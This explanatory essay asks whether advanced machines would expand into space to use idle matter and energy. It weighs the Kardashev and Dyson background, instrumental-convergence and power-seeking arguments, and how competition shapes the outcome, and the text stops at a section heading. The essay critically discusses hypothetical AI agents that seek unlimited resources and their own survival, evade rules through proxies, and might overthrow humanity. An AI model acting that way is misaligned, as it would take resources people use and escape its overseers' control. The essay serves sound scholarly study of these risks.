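# Would advanced machines expand into space to use idle resources?

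## What the forecast claims, and the background it needs

Some futurists, philosophers and engineers forecast that advanced machine intelligences would use the idle sunlight, planets and asteroids of the solar system, and would later do the same around other stars. They call a system, or a population of systems, advanced if it can plan and carry out industrial work at least as well as people can. An essay from 1978 already contains most of the idea, which draws on astronomy from the early 1960s and a theory of self-copying machines from the 1940s.

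The forecast is a chain of claims:

1. Machines become able to run industry without people, from the mine to the factory that makes more machines.
2. More matter and energy would serve these machines' purposes, whatever the purposes are.
3. The unused resources of the solar system become cheap to reach.
4. Nothing stops the machines, whether law, rivals, a human veto or some reluctance of their own.
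5. So they develop those resources, and then go further.

The forecast is weaker if any of its four premises is false. If someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has about a 41 per cent chance. That figure leaves out the separate question of whether anything can cross to another star. The premises also support each other, so multiplying four estimates made independently would give too low a result. For example, machines that can run a mine unattended would also do much to make asteroids cheap to reach. Expansion could still happen if a premise fails. If machines always need human crews, people might still industrialise the asteroids, more slowly and for their own reasons.

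### What "idle" means

An idle resource is matter or energy that no agent is using for a purpose. Sunlight is the standard example because there is so much of it. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in every direction. The Earth blocks a disc of radius R, while the light has spread over a sphere of radius d, the distance to the Sun, so the Earth's share is πR²/(4πd²). With R at 6,371 km and d at 150 million km, that is about one part in two billion, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and the rest misses the Earth.

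Human energy use is tiny beside either figure. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). That is an average of 1.9 × 10^13 watts over the year (Gurses, 2026, *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*). The Sun's output is about twenty trillion times larger.

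Calling all this energy idle assumes a user and a purpose. Edge's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, an essay on self-replicating technology, describes the light that misses the Earth as "lost sunlight", which makes sense only if somebody wanted that light. An astronomer who wants to study an undisturbed asteroid is using it by leaving it alone. Which resources are idle therefore depends on whose purposes count, and that can't be determined by physics.

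An idle resource may also not be worth using. The forecast depends on the cost of putting resources to use, and the size of a resource is a poor guide to that cost. The same essay points out that the Earth intercepts more solar energy in an hour than people use in a year (at 2025 rates the two are about equal), and that solar cells covering less than a fifth of one per cent of the land would have met all human demand at the time, about 13 trillion watts. People have known how to make solar cells for decades, yet fossil fuels still supplied 86 per cent of the world's energy in 2025, by the Energy Institute's count, and solar power supplied 8.7 per cent of its electricity. Most of the sunlight within easy reach stays idle because collecting it costs money. The same figures also give the forecast some support, since solar output grew by about 30 per cent that year as panels got cheaper.

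### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilizations into types by their energy consumption to estimate how much power an extraterrestrial civilization could put into a radio transmitter. His Type I was roughly humanity at the time, at 4 × 10^12 watts. Type II harnesses the output of its star and Type III that of its galaxy. Most writers now use Type I for a civilization that harnesses a planet's supply of energy, a reading that Gurses dates to the 1990s. Carl Sagan proposed decimal subdivisions, and the usual modern formula is K = (log10 P − 6)/10, with P in watts, so each whole step multiplies power by ten billion.

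| Power supply | Watts | Multiple of human use | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, 2025 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Type I on the modern formula | 10^16 | about 530 | 1.0 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | about 9,000 | 1.12 |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^13 | 2.06 |
| The Milky Way's stars | about 10^37 | about 6 × 10^23 | 3.1 |

Because the scale is logarithmic, small differences in rating represent large differences in power. Going from 0.73 to 2.06 means doubling the world's power supply 44 times. Kardashev assumed growth of one per cent a year and calculated that reaching Type II would take 3,200 years. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, extrapolates the growth since 1975 and projects that humanity will reach Type I around 2500.

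These dates are extrapolations and deserve little weight. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) compares the one per cent curve with six decades of energy data and finds that the two diverge substantially. Growth of one per cent a year from Kardashev's 1964 figure would give about 7 trillion watts in 2025, but the actual figure was 19 trillion. The preprint also criticizes the scale for giving the same rating to a civilization that wastes its power and one that uses it for sophisticated computation. Because the scale measures only power, a high rating doesn't prove intelligence, and an intelligent machine might have no use for one.

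### Dyson's 1960 proposal

In the passage that Ćirković (2016) quotes, Kardashev's own example of a Type II civilization was one that had successfully built a "Dyson sphere". The physicist Freeman Dyson had described such a structure four years earlier in a one-page paper, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960). Other scientists had proposed listening for alien radio signals. Dyson proposed looking for waste heat instead, because a civilization, like any working system, cannot avoid giving it off.

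Dyson took the solar system as his model and estimated the time, energy and material needed. Growth of one per cent a year multiplies industry by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years, which is very short compared with the life of a star. Taking Jupiter apart would need about 10^37 joules, as much as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three metres thick, enough to live on and to hold the machinery for collecting sunlight. Such an object would be dark to the eye but would glow in the infrared, at a wavelength of around 10 microns. Dyson explained soon afterwards that he had meant a loose collection of objects on independent orbits, now called a Dyson swarm, rather than a solid shell, which would be mechanically impossible.

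Dyson's paper argues that this is feasible, but its only support for the claim that somebody will do it is the phrase "Malthusian pressures", meaning that a population grows until it presses against its resources. Dyson was thinking of living beings who need room, and many human populations have stopped growing as they became rich. Forecasts about machines keep his estimate of the resources required but replace population growth with a different motive.

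### Self-reproducing machines

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. His solution was to use one description of the machine twice. A constructor reads the description as instructions and builds what it specifies. A copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it, and a controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Because the copier duplicates the description, the description doesn't have to contain a plan of itself, a plan of that plan, and so on without end. The new machine has the same parts and description as its parent, so it can repeat the process. Biologists found in the following years that living cells use their DNA in much the same way.

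This was a result in logic. Von Neumann gave his machine a supply of ready-made parts, but a real one would have to mine and refine its ore and make its own bearings and chips. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a self-replicating industry rather than a single robot. This is a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, which together can produce a copy of the set. Its closure is the share of its own parts, by mass or by type, that it can make without imports. Centauri Dreams' *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy* (2017) describes a plan by Philip Metzger and colleagues that would begin with only eight tonnes of robots on the Moon. These would be almost self-replicating but would still need some supplies from Earth. Later writers used the name "von Neumann probe" for a spacecraft that copies itself at each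 star it visits.

### Exploratory engineering

Nobody can test a Dyson swarm or a self-copying lunar factory, but people can use known physics to work out whether a technology they cannot yet build is possible. The engineer Eric Drexler named this practice exploratory engineering. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did it in 1903 when he calculated what a rocket would need to reach space, decades before anyone could make one. The method is good at showing that no known law forbids a technology, and it works even when details are unknown, if the margins are wide enough. It does not show when the technology will be built, or usually what it would cost. For example, Dyson's calculation for Jupiter shows that enough energy is available, but his paper does not suggest a machine that could apply it.

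### From Moravec to 2026

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Hans Moravec (1978), a roboticist then at Stanford, gave machines the central role in space because people need massive life-support equipment there and robots do not. He noted that Apollo had put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, while Viking had landed machines on Mars for one billion. He pictured solar-powered robots in the asteroid belt that would prospect for ore and carry it to unenclosed processing plants. The plants would turn it into metals, semiconductors and plastics, which other robots would make into more robots and plants. As long as the machines reproduced faster than they wore out, the system would grow exponentially, and a small share of its output would make the owner very rich.

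Each premise of the forecast has some counterpart in the essay. Moravec argues that machines take over because the economics favour an ever higher ratio of machines to people, and that their growth speeds up once people become unnecessary. The motive is competition, since the societies that can sustain the fastest expansion dominate sooner or later, and any that abstain lose out. Moravec says little about what might stop the machines. He writes that they "will explode into the universe", and the one exception he allows at that point is "prior claims", by which he seems to mean aliens. He also expected truly smart machines by about 2010, by analogy with the pace of evolution, but they had not arrived by then. This damages his timetable more than his argument, which does not depend on the year.

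Moravec wrote about competition again in later essays. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the philosophical case for the motive by arguing that agents with very different final goals would all want resources as a means to those goals. Their argument turned a remark about markets and rival nations into a claim about goal-directed agents in general.

The forecasts of 2025 and 2026 draw more on economics than astronomy. Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, describe an "industrial explosion" that starts once AI can do human cognitive work. At first AI systems direct human labourers, then robots replace the labourers, and finally very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. In a self-described rough research note, they estimate that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour, the stock of robots might double in about a year. Critics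 of such fast forecasts include the research institute Epoch AI. Still, the estimate helps explain why the subject has become less remote. Human power use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output, which would take about 1,800 years at the 2025 growth rate, but 44 years at one doubling a year if nothing got in the way.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 10^14 robots, if they were as efficient as human bodies and used 100 watts each. Going far beyond that level would overheat the planet, so growth would have to slow until industry could expand into space. They say this in a footnote and do not argue for it. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, covers the same forecast and the limits natural resources place on it.

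Companies have begun to use Kardashev's terms. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to one million satellites as orbital data centres. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company called this the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The commission granted the application in November, as Mathur reported in *Data centres in space?*. If each of the million satellites collected a full megawatt, which is more than the solar arrays of the International Space Station supply, the total would be 10^12 watts. That is a twentieth of what humanity uses now, and the Sun's output is nearly 400 trillion times greater. The plan is evidence that some people want to go in this direction, but it is a human business decision and therefore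 very little evidence of what machines would do if the decision were theirs.

### Would, could, and good

The forecast can refer to three different claims: that machines would expand into space, that they could, and that it would be good if they did. Whether they could is a question of physics and engineering, which calculations like Dyson's help answer. Whether they would do so also depends on their goals, their rivals and what they would have to give up to expand, none of which can be inferred from the amount of sunlight available. Whether expansion would be good depends on what is valuable and on what happens to people and untouched worlds in the process.

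It is easy to slip from one claim to another. Dyson writes that he is arguing only that this may have happened in other systems, not that it will happen in ours. A few paragraphs later, he writes that we should expect any intelligent species to live in an artificial biosphere around its star within a few thousand years of starting to industrialise. The budget he sets out between these statements supports the first, but he needs the Malthusian assumption to reach the second.

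Davidson and Hadshar expect that the explosion would run through all of their phases if people did not intervene. They say none of the phases is inevitable, because people may choose to stop. A reader who expects people to intervene can therefore accept every number in their note and still doubt the forecast.

Moravec claims that machines would expand into space and that this would be good. He grants that they would outclass us, but says they would take along everything we consider important, including the information in our minds and genes, and asks whether we shouldn't rejoice to see our culture become so robust. His argument depends on the machines caring enough to preserve that culture, which he treats as certain but does not defend. Davidson and Hadshar are more ambivalent about rapid industrial growth. They expect it could relieve hunger and disease, but warn that a faster industrial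 explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner.

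## Why many different goals would favor acquiring matter and energy

According to the second premise of the forecast, more matter and energy would be useful to advanced machines whatever their purposes are. Dyson's motive was population growth and Moravec's was rivalry, but this premise depends on neither. It relies on the distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help achieve something else. An agent here is any system that has goals and acts in whatever way it believes will achieve them. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, including acquiring resources. If the thesis is true, people can predict some of what machines would do without knowing their final goals.

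### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on self-improving software, set out an early general form of the argument in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He began with the economists' model of a rational agent. Such an agent has a utility function, which gives every possible future a number for how good it is, and probabilities for what each action would lead to. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

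Omohundro argues that any agent that departs from the economists' model can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will burn fuel driving in circles and never end up better off. Evolution removes weaknesses like this only when they come up in practice, but a system that can rewrite itself could search for them in advance. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems of every design to end up close to the model.

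Computing, building and moving things all take space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can still do work. Omohundro argues that having more of these helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Agents would therefore tend to use resources efficiently, try to survive, acquire more resources and look for new ways of reaching their goals. Acquiring more would lead them off the planet, where most resources are, "especially if their time horizon is very long". Omohundro's example was a chess program that ends up seeking a spaceship.

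Omohundro (2008) called these tendencies the basic AI drives. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that an agent has reason to acquire resources quickly, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. He defined a drive as a tendency that the system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it. This exception matters because it means a goal can override the drive.

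The first half of the argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent has no reason to remove an inconsistency that never harms it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of an agent that loses little by having incoherent betting odds because it never expects to meet a shrewd bookmaker. Even if every advanced machine did become perfectly rational in the economists' sense, the model would not restrict what a machine's utility function contains. An agent that gives its highest utility to a future without spaceships is as rational as the chess program. The argument therefore depends on the words "almost any goal", which Omohundro supports mostly with examples in the talks.

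### Bostrom's resource argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed this reasoning further, starting from what he calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we cannot infer a machine's final goal from its intelligence, and the instrumental goals that many final goals share become one of the few remaining bases for predicting its behavior. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, he notes, but filing them serves most of their other goals.

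Bostrom also considers an objection to his own view, which he rejects for two reasons. People accumulate wealth far beyond their physical needs largely for social reasons, such as status, mates and influence. A machine with no society to impress might therefore stop at a modest level of resources, perhaps enough computing power to run its own mind and some virtual reality.

The first reason is that the value of a resource depends on what its owner can make from it. A nickel-iron asteroid is useless to anyone without a way to refine it. With mature technology, an agent could turn generic matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, including computers to run its mind faster or for longer, new living or simulated beings, backup systems, and defenses. Bostrom thinks projects like these could easily use far more matter and energy than one planet could supply.

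The second reason is that the cost of reaching more resources would fall. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, it has to pay for only one successful launch, because the probe copies itself. A rough formula shows how much work this step does. Let F be the one-off cost of the first probe, N the number of star systems its descendants reach, and v the value to the agent of each system, after subtracting anything the agent loses by developing it. Expansion is worthwhile if

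N × v > F.

The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so the launch would still be worthwhile if v were as small as a hundred-billionth of F. But v has to be positive, so a larger N doesn't make the launch worthwhile for an agent that gets nothing from another star system or dislikes what its probes would do there. Bostrom uses two hard cases to argue that v is positive even for agents that seem to have no use for the rest of the universe.

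### The home planet and the 32 paperclips

In the first case, a superintelligence cares only about what happens in one small volume of space, such as its home planet. Bostrom argues that it would still have reasons to harvest resources elsewhere. It could use them to build computers that work out better ways of using the home planet, and to build ever stronger defenses around it. Each addition would bring less benefit than the last but would also be easier to make, so the process might go on indefinitely.

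This argument is convincing for expansion within the solar system, but less so for expansion to other stars. An agent that wanted to protect the Earth for a very long time would want to know where the asteroids are and be able to move them. It would also have to do something about the Sun, which is slowly getting brighter. Other stars would be less useful to it, because a computer ten light-years away would take at least twenty years to answer a question from home, and a defense needs to reach only as far as the threats do. Beyond that distance, the argument requires v to stay above zero even when the benefits are very small, and expansion could create new dangers for the planet.

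The second case is an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Making them takes few resources, but the agent would keep using more to check its work. Bostrom supposes that it maximizes expected utility and can never be completely certain it has succeeded, since it might have miscounted or one of the clips might not meet the specification. Each check raises the probability of success a little, and because nothing else matters to the agent, even a tiny increase is better than doing nothing.

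Suppose an agent's first count has a one in a thousand chance of error, and each check fixes nine-tenths of the errors that remain. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009, and so on. The gains never reach zero, so an agent that loses nothing by checking never stops. Now suppose the agent loses a millionth of the value of success with each check. The fourth check would raise the probability of success by 0.0000009, which is worth less than that loss, so the agent stops after three.

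Bostrom writes that the agent would pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". That condition is hard to meet, because using an asteroid to help check the paperclips would mean building machinery that might break down or provoke somebody, and either could endanger the paperclips. The agent would weigh those risks against the gains from further checking, which would by then be vanishingly small. The example shows that a goal with a small, definite target need not lead to small, definite behavior, but it doesn't show that such an agent would go to the asteroid belt.

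Part of the disagreement is over what counts as promoting a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of this. The paperclip case depends on counting any increase in the probability of success, however small, as promoting the goal. People don't usually act this way. Someone who has locked the door and checked it twice regards the job as done, even though a third check would make it slightly more likely that the door is locked.

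### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom's conclusion about unlimited acquisition applies to a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rival, and he names conditions under which it would fail. An agent that lacks the technology to acquire resources easily, or to turn raw matter into something useful, may find that gathering more isn't worth the effort, which is roughly humanity's position with the asteroids. An agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. An agent that is unsure whether other powerful superintelligences exist faces strategic questions that Bostrom says we do not fully understand. An agent might also suspect that it is living in a computer simulation, in which case its best course depends on who it thinks is running the simulation and why.

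In a footnote, Bostrom lists reasons why a singleton might decline to develop a technology. It may foresee no use for the technology, find it too expensive, have a final value that rules it out, or have bound itself by an earlier commitment. It may also fear that the technology would threaten its own stability, as a world government might avoid inventions that make rebellion easier. Self-copying probes that travel beyond their owner's control are a plausible example, although Bostrom includes them among the technologies a singleton would probably want. He does not count impatience as an obstacle to continued expansion, because he argues that discounting the future shrinks later costs along with later gains.

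Because of these exceptions, the argument is clearest for a singleton with mature technology and less clear for the long period machines would presumably go through first, when they would have rivals, owners and ordinary engineering problems.

### A model of regions an agent does not care about

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in words, while *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model for working out when an agent would leave part of the universe alone.

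The model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may consume resources or produce new ones. Space travel fits in easily: the agent can do nothing in a distant region until it has spent whatever it takes to get there. When the agent stops, it adds up the utility it gets from the final state s of every region,

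U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

and it follows whichever feasible plan makes this total largest. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region adds the same amount to U whatever state it ends in.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that may need some resources to get started, never leaves the agent with fewer than it put in, and at some point yields something new. For example, solar panels take energy to make and later return it. Their main theorem is about an agent that is indifferent to what happens in a region containing a cheap lunch. If the resources from that lunch would allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could otherwise get, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. To prove this, they compare any plan that leaves the region alone with one that uses the cheap lunch. The second plan loses nothing in the region,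 because the agent is indifferent to it, and gains something elsewhere, so the first plan was not optimal.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a "Bit Universe" in which each region is a row of bits. An agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its home region, which holds four 0s, and is indifferent to a second region, which also has four bits. If it uses only its home region, it has to burn two bits to flip the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns all four bits in the second region instead, it can flip all four at home, so it burns the second region to get twice as many 1s.

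Another theorem allows the agent to care a little about the region. The agent will still take the resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the state of the region could matter to it. In the example, the gain is two units, so the agent would still burn the second region if it valued keeping it whole at one unit (four is more than two plus one), but not if it valued that at three units.

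The model does not distinguish idle resources from resources that somebody else is using. An agent indifferent to both people and rubble would treat a region full of either the same way, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote mainly to warn about the danger to inhabited regions. They argue that abundant energy elsewhere does not make the Earth safe, since an agent that could benefit from the resources in both places would take both. By the same reasoning, plentiful sunlight on Earth would not stop an agent from expanding into space.

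The theorems hold only under certain conditions, and most of the disagreement is about those conditions. They assume a "cheap lunch", meaning that the agent can gain more resources than it uses up in getting them. Whether an asteroid qualifies depends on mining, manufacturing and transport, which a theorem about utility can't settle. The theorems also assume that holding resources is never a burden and that the agent finds the best possible plan. The paper acknowledges that literal maximization is intractable in any realistic environment, so a real system might never find such plans. Rivals appear only as part of an environment whose behavior the agent can already predict. And because only the final state counts, the agent loses nothing by gathering material for ten thousand years before it starts on its goal, so the model doesn't cover goals with any urgency.

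### How many goals point the same way

Another way to support the thesis is to ask how often an agent with a randomly drawn goal would favor keeping more options open. Turner and colleagues (2021) studied this question in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning. In this model, an agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state, with later rewards usually counting for less. A policy tells the agent what to do in every state. Turner and colleagues measured an agent's power in a given state by, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many reward functions.

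Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to a junction with three, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. If rewards are assigned to the four states at random, with no state favored, the best state is on the right three times out of four. The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the left path better, exchanging the reward on the left with one on the right makes the right path better. Turner and colleagues show that whenever the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one in this sense, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function make the larger set at least as good as the smaller one.

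This is a theorem about optimal policies. It does not show that a system trained by present methods would learn such a policy, or that the reward functions people choose resemble a random sample. Its terms also do not include matter or energy. Applying it to asteroids requires assuming that an agent with more material can reach more final states, and that the agent values those states regardless of how it reaches them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence and separates two claims within it: that something would help an agent reach its goal, and that the agent will therefore pursue it.

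The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow focuses mostly on that second claim. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he points out that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, yet he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. He also imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would only delay the milk. Some people reply that costs would be very low for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that costs are low means assuming something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out.

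He then does his own counting. He describes every possible way the world could turn out, including what the agent did to bring it about, and draws the agent's desire for each of these worlds at random and independently of the others. The expected utility of an act A is then

Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

where D(W) is how much the agent desires world W, P_A(W) is the probability of that world if the agent does A, and the sum runs over all worlds. For any single choice between two acts, Gallow proves that the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. If the choice is simply whether to mine an asteroid or leave it alone, ignorance about the agent's goals gives even odds.

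With three or more options, a bias appears toward acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with one certain result varies as much as a single random desire. An act equally likely to lead to any of four worlds averages four random desires, so its expected utility varies only half as much. The more variable act is more likely to rank highest, and also more likely to rank lowest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, which are too close to predict its choice with confidence.

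When decisions come in sequence, Gallow finds a bias toward preserving one's present desires and another toward acts that allow more choices later. He denies that the second amounts to a bias toward resources, even though matter and energy would seem to give an agent more choices. In a later reply to critics, he adds that acts which allow more choices also tend to leave more to chance, so this bias conflicts with a bias toward leaving less to chance. He says he has no idea which would be stronger in a given case.

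The obvious objection is to the random sampling, because drawing a separate desire for every world produces very strange agents. One might love a world in which it has calculated a trillion digits of π and hate another that differs only in the position of a pebble on Mars. Hardly anyone would build a machine with a goal like that. The goals people do give machines usually concern one feature of the world, such as the number of digits calculated or the health of a patient, and ignore nearly everything else. A machine with this kind of goal could use spare matter and wouldn't care where the pebble was, which is much closer to the situation Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe. Gallow reasonably asks his critics which probability distribution they would use instead. Any answer based on the goals people would actually build must also include the deadlines, budgets and prohibitions that people build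 into them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Gallow and Bostrom. He models the agent's situation as a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes, and draws the agent's utility function at random under assumptions that favor no outcome over another. He proves that power, under several possible definitions, is a convergent instrumental goal in this model. He also proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options, and where it can't, instrumental convergence does not help predict what the agent will do.

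An agent might have to choose between a secure hold on one planet and a gamble that would either win a hundred planets or lose everything. Which option gives it more power depends on its goal. An agent that needs only one planet's resources would take the secure hold, while an agent whose utility rises in proportion to the matter it controls would gamble if its chance of winning were better than one in a hundred. Predicting whether an agent will expand therefore requires knowing something about its final goal, which the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

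Tarsney finds that convergence becomes more predictive as an agent gets closer to absolute power. In the extreme case, this is because an option that would let the agent bring about any outcome it liked is at least as good as every other option, whatever the agent's goal. This fits Bostrom's restriction to singletons. It also means that the theory predicts best for nearly all-powerful agents, which we know least about, and is much less useful for predicting what the first machines able to reach an asteroid would do.

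### Goals with limits

All these arguments assume that the machines have goals in the relevant sense. Gallow asks why an intelligent system would need desires when so much technology works without them, but grants the assumption for the sake of argument. Tarsney thinks people will choose to build increasingly goal-directed systems because they would be so economically valuable. Even so, the goals could have limits, and some kinds of limit block the argument more fully than others.

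A deadline is the most dependable limit on expansion into space. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so an agent whose goal expires in four years has no reason to send anything there. Asteroids take months or years to reach, so a shorter deadline would rule them out too. A short-term goal could still lead a machine to take whatever is close at hand, including things people are using, but it removes the motive for industry in space. Limiting where a goal applies is less effective, as the home planet case shows, because distant resources can serve local ends.

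A limit on quantity helps only if the agent doesn't keep trying to raise the probability of success. One remedy is an agent that "satisfices", the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any plan that is good enough. An agent told to make 32 paperclips with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent can stop when it reaches that threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares object that satisficing permits restraint without requiring it. An agent that will accept any adequate plan might choose to build a second, more powerful agent to do the job, and that second agent may have no limits. The objection is correct, but it means only that expansion is one of the acceptable plans. Making the paperclips from a short length of wire is another, and that plan is easier to find.

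An agent could also care directly about leaving things alone. In the model of regions, such an agent places a high value on each region's present state, and it leaves a region untouched if that value exceeds anything it could gain by using the region. Omohundro doubted that limits would hold. In 2007 he suggested building them into a system's goals, but warned that the system would always be under pressure to acquire more. In a talk the following year, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he imagined giving a machine a revulsion to changing its own code, and predicted that it would build proxies to make the change for it.

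Whether he is right depends on whether the limit is part of the machine's goal or a rule added to it. If the goal favors acquiring resources and the designers add a rule against doing so, the rule is an obstacle, and a capable machine will look for a way around it. If the goal is for the asteroids to stay as they are, using a proxy to mine them would defeat it, so the machine has no reason to evade the limit. The second kind of goal is hard to write. A machine whose goal is only to avoid owning asteroids might let its proxies own them. A machine whose goal is to keep the whole solar system exactly as it is could do nothing useful, and might go to great lengths to stop anyone else from changing it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote in 2016 that it was not yet clear how to design systems that reliably avoid the convergent goals.

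A machine may also have several goals at once. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare machines to nation-states, which seek power without always destroying their competitors, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. A machine might similarly mine some asteroids to get more energy but care enough about other things to leave most of the solar system alone. The case for instrumental convergence supports the claim that machines with a wide range of goals, particularly open-ended and long-term ones, would want some more resources. It gives much less support to the claim that they would want unlimited resources, and the forecast that they would go beyond a few mines to build a Dyson swarm depends on this stronger claim. Even if most machines held back, however, any that didn't could take the large amount of resources the others left unclaimed.

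## How competition and property rules could drive or limit expansion

Suppose that firms which stay on Earth own 99 per cent of the world's machines and keep their number constant. Firms that build in space own the other 1 per cent and reinvest enough to increase their number by 10 per cent a year. After about 48 years the expanding firms own half of all machines, and after 71 years they own nine-tenths. The firms on Earth still have all their machines. The expanding firms do not have to want unlimited resources, as long as they keep reinvesting. If their machines increased by only 1 per cent a year, they would need about 460 years to reach half.

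The selection argument for expansion doesn't depend on what a typical machine would want, because it only takes a few unusual ones to start expanding if nothing stops them. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson applies the argument to humanity's descendants. He expects some of them to colonize the planets and then the stars, even if most would rather stay at home or leave the universe in its natural state. In a 1999 mailing-list message, Hanson makes the prediction about "internally-competitive populations", which excludes any population that can stop its own members from leaving.

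### Moravec's robot companies

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) describes how a population of competing machines might come about. He imagines that by the middle of this century fully automated companies supply everything people need, and taxes on them support a retired humanity. People keep the vote, and they write the law into the companies' software along with the goal of obeying it. Antitrust provisions make overgrown companies divide, and "police" clauses make lawful companies act together against outlaws.

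At this stage, the machines expand into space because customers want better products. Inventing those products takes ever larger research projects, but voters heavily tax large and dangerous facilities, which pushes companies off the Earth. In space, a company can cheaply build huge structures, use extreme energies and isolate dangerous organisms. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could grow to almost any size from local material and radio its designs back to the parent company.

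In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, Moravec supposes that a bankrupt company leaves its research division unsupervised in space. He calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines would still have the drive to compete and be efficient that their makers gave them. Moravec expects them to quickly turn all the local material into more machines, powered by all the available sunlight. He doesn't expect much war, because fighting wastes energy and a third party could consume the remains.

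Moravec calls these machines "Exes". The word also covers people who give up their legal status as humans, and their right to live on Earth, in exchange for the freedom to rebuild themselves. An Ex that fails to keep up with its neighbors is likely to be eaten. Each Ex has a detailed design that it changes often and a constitution of basic principles that it rarely changes. Constitutions that work better become more common, so selection shapes the Exes' principles even though every Ex plans ahead. Moravec thinks selection ultimately determines the outcome because no planner can see far into the future of things more complex than itself.

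Parts of this story are open to doubt. Lawmakers could anticipate bankruptcy and require every facility in space to shut down or pass to a new owner when its parent company fails. Moravec expects the inbuilt laws to matter less as the Exes rewrite themselves, but he also expects them to keep much of corporate law, because trustworthy entities find it easier to make deals. If so, they might also respect each other's claims, or an agreement to leave certain places alone. His antitrust provisions are meant for safety, but they also maintain the supply of rivals that selection depends on.

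The rush for land would eventually give way to competition over how well resources are used. Moravec (1992) argues in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that as the machines spread, undeveloped frontier makes up a smaller and smaller fraction of their territory. In a sphere with a radius of ten light-years, 27 per cent of the volume lies in the outermost light-year, but with a radius of 1,000 light-years the share is only 0.3 per cent. Most machines would therefore be far from any unclaimed matter and would compete by making better use of what they had, which Moravec compares to the miniaturization of computers. He describes a market in memory and computing time, in which entities that produce too little value shrink, disappear or merge with others. Such competition would leave little matter or sunlight idle inside the settled region, whereas a land rush could leave a lot of it claimed but unused.

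### Hanson's cosmic commons

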